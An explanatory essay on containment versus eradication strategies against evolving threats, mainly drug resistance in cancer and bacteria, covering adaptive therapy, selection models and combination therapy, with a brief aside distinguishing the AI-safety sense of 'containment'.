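# Containment versus Eradication as Responses to Evolving Threats

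## Why an attack can leave a threat harder to kill

Tumours, infections and crop pests are the usual examples of threats that reproduce and vary, and software that copies itself may be another. People can contain such a threat by holding its population at a size they can live with, or they can try to eradicate it by destroying the whole population. Some members are harder to kill than others, so an attack that kills most of them also determines which ones reproduce. If all were equally easy to kill, eradication would be the obvious choice wherever it was feasible.

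*Intra- and inter-tumor heterogeneity in a vemurafenib-resistant melanoma patient and derived xenografts* (Kemper, Krijgsman and colleagues, 2015) follows one man through this process. Doctors diagnosed him with melanoma, a skin cancer, in December 2011, when he was 34. Surgeons removed the tumour, but within four months the cancer had returned and spread. Its cells carried a mutation in the gene BRAF that keeps a growth signal switched on, so in April 2012 he began taking vemurafenib, a drug that blocks the mutant protein. His tumours had shrunk after two months, but after four the cancer was growing again, although he was still taking the drug. Surgeons removed five of the tumours, but others soon grew at the same sites, and he died shortly after switching to a different treatment.

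The five tumours were resistant to the drug for different reasons. Three had extra copies of the mutant BRAF gene, and because the copied stretch of DNA differed in size between tumours, the change had probably happened three separate times. A fourth made an abnormal, shortened BRAF protein. The fifth had a small insertion in MEK1, a gene that acts further down the same signalling chain. Kemper and colleagues then found the same MEK1 insertion in one fragment of a tumour that surgeons had removed before treatment, so some of the cells resistant to vemurafenib were there before the first dose.

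His case was typical. In the trial that compared vemurafenib with the older chemotherapy, 48% of patients responded to vemurafenib and 5% to chemotherapy, but almost everyone who took vemurafenib became resistant after about six months. The review *Drug-tolerant persister cells in cancer* describes the same pattern of a deep first response followed by relapse in advanced lung and breast cancers treated with other modern drugs.

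### Selection in a treated population

Natural selection explains most of why an attack can leave a threat harder to kill. Tumour cells vary, and they pass on their differences when they divide. Some of these differences affect whether a cell survives a drug. Cells that the drug kills leave no descendants, so the survivors' traits become more common. This can happen even if no individual cell changes in response to the drug.

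A sensitive type is a variant that the available treatment kills or stops. A resistant type survives the treatment and passes that ability on. Both labels are relative to a particular treatment. In the laboratory, fairly low doses of another drug, trametinib, killed melanoma cells with the MEK1 insertion. The labels also simplify a matter of degree. Microbiologists grow a strain of bacteria on rising concentrations of an antibiotic and call it resistant if the lowest concentration that prevents a colony from forming is above an agreed cut-off. The two-way split is reasonable for bacteria because strains often fall into two clusters on this scale, as Blanquart (2019) points out in *Evolutionary epidemiology models to predict the dynamics of antibiotic resistance*.

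A resistant type benefits from a drug both by surviving it and by losing its competitors. The malaria study *Competitive release of drug resistance following drug treatment* describes the second benefit. Parasites of different strains in one host share limited resources and face the same immune response, so each strain limits the others' growth. When a drug kills the sensitive strain, the resistant strain expands into the space it leaves. Competitive release is this faster growth of resistant types once treatment has removed their sensitive competitors. In tumours, the contested resources include oxygen and glucose.

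Resistant types can also lose growth or competitive ability when no treatment is present, a loss known as the cost of resistance. The MEK1 insertion probably caused such a loss. Melanoma cells that carried it grew faster on a low dose of a drug against the signalling chain than on no drug, apparently because the mutation drives the growth signal so hard that it slows the cells, and a little of the drug brings the signal back towards normal. Mackiewicz-Wysocka, Krokowicz and colleagues (2014), in *Resistance to Vemurafenib Can Be Reversible After Treatment Interruption*, report a 59-year-old woman whose melanoma lost its resistance after a break in treatment. Sensitive cells may have outgrown slower-growing resistant ones during the break, but the resistant cells may equally have changed back one by one, and one case is not enough to tell which happened.

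Resistance often handicaps cancer cells when no drug is present, but nobody can assume that it does in a given tumour. *A Systematic Review of Evidence for the Cost of Therapeutic Resistance* (Kane, Mestas and colleagues, 2025) covers 47 experiments in which researchers grew resistant and sensitive cancer cells together without any drug. The sensitive cells outgrew the resistant ones in 32 experiments, the resistant cells outgrew the sensitive ones in 13, and neither had an advantage in 2. The results varied with the mechanism of resistance, and only two of the six experiments on cells that resisted by rewiring their metabolism found a handicap. Even a resistant cell with no handicap grows more slowly in a crowd than alone, because equally fit cells still compete for the same oxygen.

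However, sensitive cells that survive keep dividing, and occasionally a mutation makes one of their offspring resistant. A population's variant supply is the rate at which it produces new resistant types. In living things, this rate rises with the population's size and how long it persists.

The last basic term, the tolerated burden, is the largest population whose harm we can live with. Hansen, Woods and Read (2017), in *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent*, call it the "acceptable burden" and consider a treatment to have failed when the population exceeds it. They expect the idea to make many clinicians uneasy. The tolerated burden is zero for bacterial meningitis, but many people carry bacteria in the gut or urine without symptoms and don't need treatment.

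### Where resistance comes from

A resistant type can exist before treatment starts or arise by random mutation during treatment, or the treatment itself can produce it. These origins are easy to confuse because all three end with a population that the drug no longer affects.

Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück devised the classic test of whether resistance arises before exposure or because of it in the 1940s, and Greene, Gevertz and Sontag (2019) explain its logic in *Mathematical Approach to Differentiate Spontaneous and Induced Evolution to Drug Resistance*. Luria and Delbrück grew many separate cultures of bacteria and spread them on plates with a virus that kills bacteria. If contact with the virus causes resistance, every bacterium has the same small chance of becoming resistant, and the number of surviving colonies should vary little from plate to plate, with a variance about equal to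 the mean (a Poisson distribution). If mutations instead occur at random while the cultures are growing, an early mutation leaves many resistant descendants and a late one leaves few, so the number of colonies should vary greatly. The number did vary greatly, which showed that the mutations had occurred before the bacteria met the virus.

The melanoma had pre-existing resistance of this kind, which is hard to rule out elsewhere because resistant cells may be too rare to detect. The review *Tumor cell-intrinsic phenotypic plasticity facilitates adaptive cellular reprogramming driving acquired drug resistance* describes an experiment in which Hata and colleagues exposed 1,260 pools of lung-cancer cells to the drug gefitinib. Ninety pools resumed fast growth within two or three weeks, while others took up to 40 weeks. By tagging cells with genetic barcodes, Hata and colleagues traced the early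 recoveries to resistant cells that had been present before treatment, at frequencies too low for standard sequencing to detect. The longer delays in other pools are consistent with resistance that arose during treatment.

Treatment can induce resistance in two ways. Some cancer drugs damage DNA and so cause mutations, a few of which confer resistance, and these changes are generally permanent. Other drugs switch on a defence that the cell already has. Greene and colleagues describe an experiment by Pisco and colleagues on leukaemia cells treated with the drug vincristine. Within a day or two, many cells were making more of a membrane pump that expels drugs, mostly because individual cells had turned the pump on. Selection of cells that already had the pump contributed much less. This second form of resistance can appear quickly and can often fade.

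A further complication is persister cells, which survive a drug by entering a reversible, usually slow-growing state, without any mutation for resistance. Biologists first noticed them in bacteria, where a few exist even when no antibiotic is present. In cancer, there is growing evidence that drugs push cells into this state. In both cancer and bacteria, it is still unclear to what extent persisters exist before treatment or result from it. The line between persistence and lasting resistance is also not sharp, because a persister population can gradually acquire permanent changes, according to *Targeting tumor transition windows*.

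The best dosing schedule depends on how resistance arises. In Greene and colleagues' model, a steady dose controls a tumour for longer than a pulsed one if the drug merely selects among existing variants, but the pulsed dose does better if the drug induces resistance. Gunnarsson (2026), in *Sharp transitions between optimal therapy regimes reveal robust dosing strategies*, modelled drugs that induce tolerance and found that the best schedule depends on how they do so. If the drug only speeds the switch into the tolerant state, and inducing tolerance takes a higher dose than killing, a low continuous dose is best. If killing and induction happen over the same range of doses, the maximum dose is best. If the drug only stops tolerant cells from turning back, and does so at doses too low to kill, the best schedule is the maximum dose with breaks, which let tolerant cells become sensitive again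 so that the next dose can kill them.

### Containment, elimination and eradication

Containment means holding an established population at or below a tolerable size without trying to destroy it. The nearest term in public health is "control". Dowdle's *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* defines control as reducing a disease to a locally acceptable level through deliberate efforts that must continue. Elimination is a reduction to zero in one region, which also takes continuing effort because the disease can return from elsewhere. Eradication is a permanent reduction to zero worldwide, after which the effort can stop. Dowdle's examples are diarrhoeal diseases for control, measles and polio for the elimination of an infection, and smallpox for eradication. Dowdle lists no example of extinction, where the agent no longer exists even in a laboratory.

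These definitions come from a 1997 workshop, and the World Health Organization still builds on them, but in practice people use the terms more loosely. Khawar, Donovan and colleagues (2023), in *Elimination and eradication goals for communicable diseases*, sorted the official goals for 27 infectious conditions into nine kinds and found that six, including "elimination as a public health problem", amounted to control. Smallpox was the only human disease for which anyone had met an eradication goal.

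The same terms apply to a patient if one treats the body as the whole world. A cure is then an eradication, and clearing one organ while cancer persists in another is only an elimination. Hansen and colleagues define aggressive treatment as removing all the sensitive cells as quickly as possible. This is a cure only if no resistant cells exist. Otherwise, it leaves a smaller population made up entirely of resistant cells.

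Containment here means only holding a population that is already at large to a tolerable size. The word has other meanings in work on AI. Writers on AI safety often use it for keeping an AI system inside a sandbox, a sealed computing environment, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses it for cutting a runaway system off from what it needs to survive.

### The dilemma

For about a century, doctors have mostly assumed that aggressive treatment is the best way to prevent resistance, because dead microbes do not mutate. Paul Ehrlich urged them to hit infections hard, and Alexander Fleming warned against using too little penicillin. But according to Hansen and colleagues, decades of watching pesticides fail convinced people in agriculture that the chemicals stay effective longer when farmers use them to contain pests rather than eradicate them.

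Day and Read (2016), in *Does High-Dose Antimicrobial Chemotherapy Prevent the Evolution of Resistance?*, put both lines of reasoning into one expression. They write the chance that resistance emerges in a patient as roughly 1 − e^(−H), where H, the hazard, is the sum of two parts:

H = D + S

D is the hazard from resistant mutants that appear during treatment. It equals the rate at which mutants appear at each moment, multiplied by the chance that such a mutant avoids dying out while still rare, added up over the whole treatment. S is the hazard from resistant microbes already present on the first day.

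Raising the dose kills sensitive microbes sooner, so fewer mutants appear, which lowers D. But it also removes the competitors that were holding resistant microbes back, so each new mutant has a better chance of escaping, and so does every resistant microbe that was there at the start. This pushes D back up and raises S. A higher dose therefore reduces the supply of new variants but strengthens selection for those that already exist. A lower dose preserves the competition but leaves a larger sensitive population that goes on producing mutants.

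Day and Read conclude that the best dose is either the largest the patient can tolerate or the smallest that works, depending on the case, and that the worst typically lies somewhere in between. Their argument applies only to resistance so strong that no safe dose suppresses it. There is no dilemma where a safe treatment kills every variant, and they give the example of HIV in patients who take the recommended combination of drugs without fail.

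It also assumes that a higher dose means fewer mutations. In *Drug-induced resistance evolution necessitates less aggressive treatment*, Kuosmanen, Cairns and colleagues (2021) instead let treatment raise the mutation rate. In their model, an intermediate dose gives the greatest chance of a cure, which is nearly the opposite of Day and Read's advice. Much of the difference depends on where the variants originate.

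People who accept all of this can still disagree about what to do with a particular threat. Four questions divide them.

- **Do sensitive survivors hold resistant ones back?** Containment gains most where they do. The two types have to compete for something, and closely enough for it to matter. A sensitive cell in a tumour in the armpit can hardly crowd out a resistant one in the back.
- **Can anyone reach the last survivor?** Dowdle's conditions for eradicating a disease are a measure that stops transmission, a test good enough to find the infections that remain, and the absence of a reservoir, meaning a source outside the treated population from which the disease can return. If these fail, an attempt at eradication may end as nothing more than a severe bout of selection.
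- **How much harm does a tolerated population do?** A patient may live for years with a stable tumour. With meningitis there is nothing to tolerate.
- **Where do new variants come from?** If they come from the surviving population, shrinking it helps. If the treatment induces them, more treatment may make things worse. They can also arrive from outside: Blanquart reports that more than 90% of drug resistance in tuberculosis is in strains that patients caught already resistant, and no choice of dose for one patient could have prevented that patient from catching one.

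## The case for containment

The argument for containment begins with a patient whose cancer doctors cannot expect to cure. The drug cannot kill the resistant cells, so only competition from drug-sensitive cells slows their growth. Advocates conclude that doctors should use the drug to keep the tumour at a size the patient can live with, and should not try to shrink it further.

### From crop pests to tumours

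In 2009, the radiologist Robert Gatenby argued for containing cancer rather than trying to eradicate it, an idea he took from farming. *Does Curing Cancer Kill Patients*, his essay for Project Syndicate, describes how the diamondback moth first appeared in Illinois in 1854 and spread across North America within fifty years. Farmers tried to wipe it out with insecticides, but the effect never lasted, and in the late 1980s biologists found strains that resisted every known insecticide. Most farmers now spray only when the infestation passes a threshold.

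Entomologists had worked out this approach decades earlier. Seyedi, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Resistance Management for Cancer*, trace it to a 1959 paper on "integrated control", in which Stern and colleagues combined chemical and biological methods to keep pests below the level at which they do economic damage. According to *Spatial structure impacts adaptive therapy by shaping intra-tumoral competition*, the entomologist Axel Melander had already reported in 1914 that more than 90% of the San Jose scale insects at a site in Washington State were surviving a sulphur-lime spray. He suggested, among other things, spraying less aggressively so that sensitive insects would survive and breed with resistant ones.

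Some farmers leave refuges unsprayed partly so that susceptible pests survive and interbreed with resistant ones. This can't work in a tumour, because tumour cells don't mate. Gatenby's version of containment relies instead on competition between drug-sensitive and resistant cells, so success in farming supports it only indirectly.

Adaptive therapy is cancer treatment that doctors reduce or pause as the tumour responds, so that sensitive cells survive to compete with resistant ones. The original proposal, in *Adaptive Therapy* (Gatenby et al., 2009), was for doctors to keep adjusting the dose to hold the tumour at a fixed size. The paper called this "treatment-for-stability", as opposed to "treatment-for-cure". In its simulations, this approach prolonged survival far more than either high doses or regular low ones, and it also did better in an experiment on mice with a human ovarian cancer.

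Their explanation relied heavily on the idea that resistant cells grow more slowly. A cell that pumps out a drug or breaks it down uses energy that it could have used to divide. Other cells survive treatment only because they are in parts of the tumour with little blood or oxygen, where growth is slow anyway. Gatenby took the rarity of resistant cells in untreated tumours as a sign that they are at a disadvantage.

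The rarity of resistant cells before treatment is weak evidence that resistance carries a disadvantage, because they would be rare even without one. In *A theoretical analysis of tumour containment*, Viossat and Noble (2021) use a standard formula to estimate how many resistant cells a tumour of ten billion cells contains before treatment. With a mutation rate of one in a million and equal growth rates for both types, they estimate about 230,000, or 0.002% of the tumour. Later theory showed that the case for containment doesn't require resistant cells to have a disadvantage. The case would be much weaker if it did, since not all resistant cells have one.

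### A model with two types of cell

The simplest model has sensitive cells, S, and resistant cells, R. Their total is N, and K is the most cells that the surrounding tissue can support. Each day the resistant population grows, per cell, at the rate

r(1 − N/K)

where r is the growth rate without any crowding. When the tissue is nearly empty, resistant cells grow at almost the full rate r, and when N reaches K they stop growing. A sensitive neighbour slows a resistant cell exactly as much as a resistant neighbour does, so resistance carries no cost in this model. Treatment removes only sensitive cells. Hansen and colleagues build on the same logistic equation, and add terms for immunity and mutation.

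Suppose that r is 0.03 per day, so an uncrowded population doubles about every 23 days. Strobl, West and colleagues use a similar value, 0.027, for prostate cancer in *Turnover modulates the need for a cost of resistance in adaptive therapy*. Suppose also that the tumour has reached 0.5K, the largest size the patient can tolerate, and that 0.001K of it, or one cell in 500, is resistant. Treatment has failed once the resistant cells alone reach 0.5K.

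If the drug kills every sensitive cell on the first day, the resistant cells have the tissue almost to themselves. They grow at nearly 3% a day at first and slow down only as they begin to crowd one another. Writing P for the tolerated burden and R₀ for the starting number of resistant cells, the time to failure is

(1/r) × ln[P(K − R₀) / (R₀(K − P))]

which comes to about 230 days. If doctors instead remove just enough sensitive cells to hold the total at 0.5K, the tissue is half full throughout. The resistant cells then grow at a steady 1.5% a day, and the time to failure is

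ln(P/R₀) / (r(1 − P/K))

or about 414 days. The comparison changes a great deal with the tolerated burden:

| Tolerated burden | Days to failure if all sensitive cells die at once | Days to failure if doctors hold the total at the tolerated burden | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1K | 157 | 171 | 1.1 |
| 0.5K | 230 | 414 | 1.8 |
| 0.8K | 276 | 1,114 | 4.0 |

Containment gains time only because the other tumour cells crowd the resistant ones and slow their growth. In a tumour held at a tenth of its carrying capacity (0.1K), crowding slows that growth by only a tenth, so the patient lives with a tumour for months to gain two extra weeks. At 0.8K, crowding slows it by four-fifths.

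The gain also shrinks if resistance is already common. With a tolerated burden of 0.5K and resistant cells starting at 0.1K, a fifth of the tumour, the times are about 73 days under eradication and 107 days under containment. Containment then gains 34 days, compared with 184 in the original example.

Nobody can simply look up K for a real tumour, so it is hard to say where real tumours fall in this table. Strobl and colleagues point out that a solid tumour is probably far below the size limit set by the whole body, but may be close to the limit set by the tissue around it. Different parts of one tumour may have different limits, and the limits change as the tumour recruits blood vessels or invades its surroundings.

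### What Viossat and Noble proved

The worked example uses one particular equation. Viossat and Noble proved that containment comes out ahead for a much wider class of models. They make four assumptions:

- Sensitive cells grow when untreated, and a higher dose never makes them grow faster.
- The drug has no effect on resistant cells.
- Adding sensitive cells never makes resistant cells grow faster.
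- Mutations that occur after treatment starts are too few to matter.

Under these assumptions, holding a tumour at exactly a given size until no sensitive cells remain keeps it from exceeding that size for as long as possible. Among treatments that eventually remove all the sensitive cells, killing them on the first day is the worst.

The proof follows the resistant population in small steps. In the model, the time it needs to grow from 1,000 cells to 1,001 depends only on how many sensitive cells are present at that point. If doctors are holding the tumour at the limit, there are as many sensitive cells as the limit allows, so the step takes at least as long as it would under any other treatment that respects the limit. The same is true of every later step, so the resistant cells take longest to fill the tumour under containment.

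Containment lasts longer than eradication in the model, but how much longer depends on how steeply growth falls as the tumour fills. In their simulations, Viossat and Noble use the Gompertz equation, in which the growth rate per cell is proportional to ln(K/N), where N is the number of cells and K is the most the tumour can hold. Their example tumour has ten billion cells and a K of two trillion, so it is only 0.5% full. In a logistic model with the same K, the sensitive cells would slow the resistant cells' growth by only 0.5%, and containment would have almost no benefit. In the Gompertz model, killing all the sensitive cells makes the remaining 230,000 resistant cells grow three times as fast.

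For this model, the time for which ideal containment keeps the tumour at or below its starting size, divided by the time for which instant killing does so, is

x / ln(1 + x), where x = ln(N₀/R₀) / ln(K/N₀)

and N₀ is the tumour's starting size. The ratio rises when resistant cells are rarer or the tumour is closer to K. In the example x is about 2, and the times are 340 and 186 days.

Viossat and Noble prefer the Gompertz equation because it describes tumour growth better than the logistic one. But a good fit to whole tumours is only indirect evidence about how a few resistant cells behave after a drug has killed the rest. They suggest measuring directly how much faster resistant cells grow once the sensitive ones are gone, and the case for containment depends heavily on the result.

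Doctors can't kill all the sensitive cells instantly or give unlimited doses, so Viossat and Noble also simulated treatments with a maximum dose. They set the tolerable size at seven times the starting size and the lethal size at fifty times.

| Treatment | Days until the tumour exceeds its starting size | Days until it exceeds the tolerable size | Days until it reaches the lethal size |
|---|---|---|---|
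| None | 0 | 77 | 226 |
| Maximum dose throughout | 236 | 314 | 463 |
| Maximum dose on and off, between half the starting size and the starting size | 317 | 398 | 547 |
| Continuous containment at the starting size | 318 | 418 | 568 |
| Continuous containment at the tolerable size | 0 | 580 | 767 |

In adaptive therapy, doctors start and stop the drug according to the tumour's size, as they did in the first trial in patients. In *A survey of open questions in adaptive therapy*, West, Kim and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary intermittent therapy, in which doctors give the drug periodically without adapting the schedule to the tumour.

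Containment at the maximum tolerable size keeps the tumour tolerable for about six months longer than the on-and-off schedule. Nearly all of that gain comes from the higher size limit. When both treatments use the starting size as the limit, continuous containment gains only about 20 days. The on-and-off schedule loses those days because the tumour spends part of each cycle well below the limit, where there is less crowding. Pausing treatment sooner, once the tumour has shrunk by a fifth instead of a half, recovers most of the difference.

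The higher ceiling means letting the tumour grow sevenfold before starting treatment, which few patients would accept based on a model. In theory, holding the tumour just below its lethal size would give the longest survival. Viossat and Noble call this extremely dangerous, because a patient whose doctor overestimated that size would soon die. They recommend that trials start by containing tumours at their initial size or another fairly small size.

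A constant dose can do almost as well as continuous adjustment if it is right for the patient. The best constant dose in the simulations kept the tumour tolerable for 397 days. But doctors rarely know the right dose in advance, and one that is slightly too high or too low can do much worse. They can get close to the best result by adjusting the dose to the size of the tumour, without knowing how many cells are resistant or why.

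No treatment schedule seems to avoid the trade-off between keeping a tumour small and slowing resistance. *Do mechanisms matter?* (Buhler, Terry and colleagues, 2021) compared treatments across eleven models, some of which included healthy cells, immune cells or hormones. In almost all of them, treatments that delayed resistance for longer also left more cancer cells in the body, and adaptive and intermittent schedules followed the same trade-off curve. This is because, while resistant cells are rare, their growth depends on the average number of sensitive cells over time. The timing of treatment breaks matters mainly because it changes that average.

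### What a cost of resistance adds

Strobl and colleagues asked whether adaptive therapy requires resistant cells to be less fit than sensitive ones in the absence of the drug. They used a logistic model to compare the on-and-off schedule with continuous treatment at the maximum dose. When resistant and sensitive cells were equally fit, adaptive therapy delayed progression by 3 to 104 days if 1% of the cells were resistant at the start, and by 19 to 211 days if 0.1% were. The gains were largest in the most crowded tumours. When 10% of the cells were resistant at the start, the tumour never shrank enough to trigger a break in treatment, so the two treatments were identical.

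A fitness penalty from resistance can still help, depending on its type. If resistance halves the growth rate r in the worked example with a tolerated burden of 0.5K, both times double, to about 460 days under eradication and 829 days under containment. The patient gains more days from containment than before, but the ratio between the two times stays the same.

Suppose instead that resistant cells grow at the normal rate but compete badly, so that one sensitive cell crowds them as much as one and a half resistant cells would. Containment then lasts about 736 days. If treatment kills all the sensitive cells, control still lasts 230 days, because no sensitive cells remain to crowd the resistant ones. If one sensitive cell crowded them as much as more than two resistant cells would, the few resistant cells in a contained tumour would dwindle, and containment could last indefinitely.

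Viossat and Noble derive a similar but much stricter condition for permanent control in their Gompertz model. The tolerable tumour size there is only 3.5% of K, so if resistance did not also lower K, each sensitive cell would have to count for about 29 resistant ones. They also point out that the cycle of treatment and breaks can repeat forever only if the number of resistant cells falls during each break by enough to offset their growth during treatment. A fall in their share of the tumour is not enough, since that can happen simply because sensitive cells are growing faster.

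Strobl and colleagues found that cell death can partly substitute for a growth penalty from resistance. Tumour cells constantly die from starvation or immune attack, which the model so far has left out. Suppose that in the worked example 1% of cells die each day regardless of crowding. Uncrowded resistant cells now grow at 2% a day instead of 3%, and at 0.5K they grow at 0.5% instead of 1.5%. Crowding that halved their growth before now cuts it by three-quarters. With a death rate of 1.5% a day, even a fully resistant tumour could not grow beyond 0.5K, and the doctors' choice of strategy would no longer matter.

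To test this, Strobl and colleagues fitted their model to records from 67 prostate cancer patients who had received hormone treatment with breaks, and obtained usable fits for 52. Neither the estimated cost nor the estimated death rate differed clearly between patients who relapsed and those who did not, but the sum of the two was lower in those who relapsed. This evidence is suggestive at best, because they did not measure either quantity directly and inferred four unknowns per patient from monthly blood tests.

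### When containment loses

Hansen and colleagues worked out when the new mutants that sensitive cells produce outweigh the benefit of crowding. Crowding can only slow resistant cells that already exist, so its benefit grows with their number. The supply of new mutants from sensitive cells doesn't depend on how many resistant cells there are. There is therefore a break-even number of resistant cells, which Hansen and colleagues call the balance threshold. In the notation of the worked example, and with no cost of resistance, it is

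ε(K − P)

where ε is the fraction of sensitive cells' offspring that mutate to resistance.

If resistant cells start above this threshold, containment delays failure longer than aggressive treatment does. If they start below it, a contained population produces resistant cells faster than crowding suppresses them. Containment then does worse at first, but may make up the difference once resistant cells pass the threshold. If the tolerated burden is itself below the threshold, aggressive treatment always delays failure longer.

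With a mutation rate of one in a million and a tolerated burden of 0.5K, the threshold is 0.0000005K. The worked example started with 2,000 times as many resistant cells, so adding mutation would hardly change its result. This also helps explain why Viossat and Noble could leave out later mutations. Their tumour already contained 230,000 resistant cells, and they checked that further random mutations made little difference. Alvarez and Viossat (2022) have since extended the mathematics to allow for mutation during treatment in *Tumor containment for Norton-Simon models*. The threshold matters more for a small infection, which may contain few or no resistant cells.

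Hansen and colleagues also found that a cost of resistance can weaken the case for containment. If resistant cells replicate more slowly, crowding reduces their growth by less and the threshold rises, whereas it falls if they are weaker competitors. Knowing that resistance has a cost is therefore not enough to choose a strategy.

Doctors often can't detect resistant cells when they have to choose a treatment, so they can't tell which side of the threshold a patient is on. Hansen and colleagues warn against trying containment just because aggressive treatment is almost sure to fail, since containment may fail even sooner.

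### Where its proponents would use it

The models measure success by time and leave out some of the harm a larger tumour can do to a patient. Viossat and Noble list a higher risk of spread, wasting and the emergence of more aggressive cells. But patients may suffer less from the drug under containment. Hansen and colleagues would begin with patients who can tolerate a fairly large and easily measured tumour burden. They also suggest containment in palliative care, where the side effects of aggressive chemotherapy can be severe, and for patients in whom aggressive treatment has failed and no other drug is available.

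Containment also requires sensitive and resistant cells to compete strongly enough. In the model of *Conditional Success of Adaptive Therapy* (2025), adaptive therapy under weak competition can end with resistant cells in the majority. Viossat and Noble expect the maximum dose to do better than containment if the two types don't compete at all, or if a tumour's growth per cell speeds up as it gets larger. Partial resistance also weakens the case for containment, since a high enough dose can then act on the resistant cells directly. It may be best to contain such a tumour at first and switch to the maximum dose before the low dose stops working.

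Buhler and colleagues found another exception in a model where cancer cells grow poorly when there are few of them. Some adaptive schedules did badly in this model because they stopped treatment when a little more would have pushed the population below the size it needed to recover.

Proponents recommend containment only where resistance is already present or unavoidable. Gatenby accepts that aggressive chemotherapy can consistently cure some cancers, including Hodgkin's lymphoma and testicular cancer, and he doesn't want researchers to stop looking for cures. Seyedi and colleagues would weigh the evidence that a cancer is curable against the patient's age and frailty and the side effects of each treatment. They expect control to be easier to accept for an elderly patient than for a child.

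However, the best candidates for containment may also be the best candidates for a cure. In Strobl and colleagues' model, adaptive therapy gains the most time in tumours with few resistant cells and a high rate of cell death, where resistance greatly reduces cell fitness. Continuous treatment only just fails to eradicate these same tumours in the model, and it might have succeeded in a real patient.

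## The case for eradication

Advocates of eradication argue that resistance is often avoidable. A population produces resistant types only while it is reproducing, so a fast attack on a small population may eliminate it before any resistant type appears. Several drugs together may also kill cells that would survive any one of them alone.

### Fleming's rule

Alexander Fleming made the best-known version of this argument in *Penicillin*, his 1945 Nobel lecture, where he advised, "If you use penicillin, use enough." He said doctors need not worry about giving too much, because penicillin is practically harmless to people, but giving too little was dangerous. It was easy to make microbes resistant in the laboratory by exposing them to doses that did not kill them, he said, and the same thing had occasionally happened in patients. Fleming imagined a Mr X who buys penicillin for a sore throat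 and takes too little. His streptococci become resistant, his wife catches them, and she dies of pneumonia because penicillin no longer works.

Fleming described the low dose as educating the microbes, as if each one learned to resist. The modern argument doesn't assume that individual microbes learn. Huijben, Bell and colleagues (2013), in *Aggressive Chemotherapy and the Selection of Drug Resistant Pathogens*, sum it up as "dead bugs can't evolve". Day and Read add that a high dose also kills partly resistant strains. This matters when full resistance takes several mutations, because fully resistant strains then evolve from partly resistant ones.

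Huijben and colleagues criticize the rule, but they accept it where doctors can safely give enough of a drug to kill every pathogen, including mutants. The drug will then work forever, as long as doctors always give enough. In their view, the real problem begins when toxicity or cost limits the dose. A picture in Fleming's own lecture shows what can go wrong. On one of his culture plates, staphylococci had completely suppressed a second species that penicillin does not affect, but that species grew abundantly wherever penicillin held the staphylococci back.

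The disagreement is therefore partly about how often drugs can kill the entire population, which depends on its size, how fast it dies and how many different drugs are available.

### The supply of new variants

Suppose that an infection or tumour contains N sensitive cells and no resistant ones. The cells divide at rate b, and under treatment enough of them die that the population shrinks at net rate d. After time t, Ne^(−dt) cells remain. Adding up all the divisions from the start of treatment until extinction gives bN/d. If each division produces a resistant cell with probability m, the expected number of new resistant cells is about

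mbN/d

*The many dimensions of combination therapy* (Nyhoegen, Bonhoeffer and Uecker, 2024) derives essentially this formula for bacteria under antibiotics. The number of new mutants follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance that none appears is e^(−mbN/d).

With a mutation probability of one in a billion, 100 million cells, and b equal to d, the expected number is 0.1 and the chance of none is about 90%. If doctors instead hold the population at 100 million for 100 generations, it goes through ten billion divisions and produces about ten resistant cells. The chance of none is then about 1 in 22,000. The same calculation for other population sizes gives:

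| Cells at the start | New resistant cells expected during eradication | Chance of none during eradication | New resistant cells expected over 100 generations at constant size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.01 | 99% | 1 |
| 100 million | 0.1 | 90% | 10 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 37% | 100 |
| 10 billion | 10 | 0.005% | 1,000 |

These figures overstate the danger under both strategies because they count every resistant cell that appears, including those that die without leaving lasting descendants. *Evolutionary rescue* (Alexander, Martin and colleagues, 2014) notes that a shrinking population is also more likely than a stable one to lose a beneficial mutation, and describes a declining population as being in a race between adaptation and extinction.

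Doubling the rate of decline halves the supply of mutants, and so does starting with half as many cells. If two drugs shrink the population equally fast, the one that stops cells from dividing allows fewer new mutants than the one that kills them, because cells divide fewer times. Although each of those mutants is more likely to survive, Nyhoegen and colleagues proved that the smaller supply outweighs this. But if resistant cells exist before treatment, the drug that kills cells can be the better choice.

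The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that no resistant cell exists when treatment starts. A population that grew from one cell to 100 million without any deaths has already been through about 100 million divisions. The expected number of resistance mutations before treatment is therefore 0.1, the same as during treatment, and the chance that none occurs in either period is about 82%. The assumption soon fails as populations get larger. Viossat and Noble's ten-billion-cell tumour, for example, already contained some 230,000 resistant cells.

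Evidence from short bacterial infections fits the calculation fairly well. Blanquart cites a study of 51 patients who had *Staphylococcus aureus* in their blood and were treated for 26 days on average. Resistance to the antibiotic vancomycin increased in only five episodes. In several common species, researchers have seen new resistance evolve within a patient only in exceptionally long infections. However, few studies take samples before and after a short course of antibiotics, so researchers may be missing cases.

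### Why two drugs at once

Any large population probably contains cells that resist a given drug, so advocates of eradication usually want to use more than one. Suppose that resistance to each of two drugs, A and B, occurs independently in one cell in 100 million. A population of a billion cells then contains about ten that resist A and about ten that resist B. The expected number that resist both is

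10⁹ × 10⁻⁸ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻⁷

so only about one such population in ten million would contain a doubly resistant cell. If doctors give both drugs together, B kills the ten cells that resist A, and A kills the ten that resist B. Each drug has to be strong enough to do this without the other's help.

Giving the drugs one after the other loses the advantage of giving them together. If A comes first, the ten cells that resist it survive and can grow back to a billion. If one cell in 100 million resists B, about ten of that billion will resist both drugs. When doctors switch to B, it fails for the same reason A did.

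Cross-resistance, in which one mutation protects a cell against both drugs, does similar damage. If such a mutation occurs in one cell in 100 million, about ten cells resist both drugs from the start. Komarova, Katouli and Wodarz (2009), in *Combination of Two but Not Three Current Targeted Drugs Can Improve Therapy*, describe an example in chronic myeloid leukaemia, a slow-growing blood cancer. Most mutations that cause resistance to one of the drugs imatinib, dasatinib and nilotinib leave the other two effective, but T315I causes resistance to all three. In their calculations, two of the drugs still do better than one, because the second works against cells that resist only the first, but adding the third brings no further benefit.

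Bozic, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics of cancer in response to targeted combination therapy*, worked out the odds for solid tumours. They took growth and shrinkage rates from 68 tumours in 20 melanoma patients on vemurafenib, the drug that failed the patient described at the start. From earlier studies they estimated that about 50 different mutations can defeat a typical drug of this kind, each with a probability of about one in a billion per division. If no mutation defeats both drugs, the expected number of doubly resistant cells in a tumour of M cells is about

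M n₁ n₂ μ², where μ = (u/s) ln(Ms)

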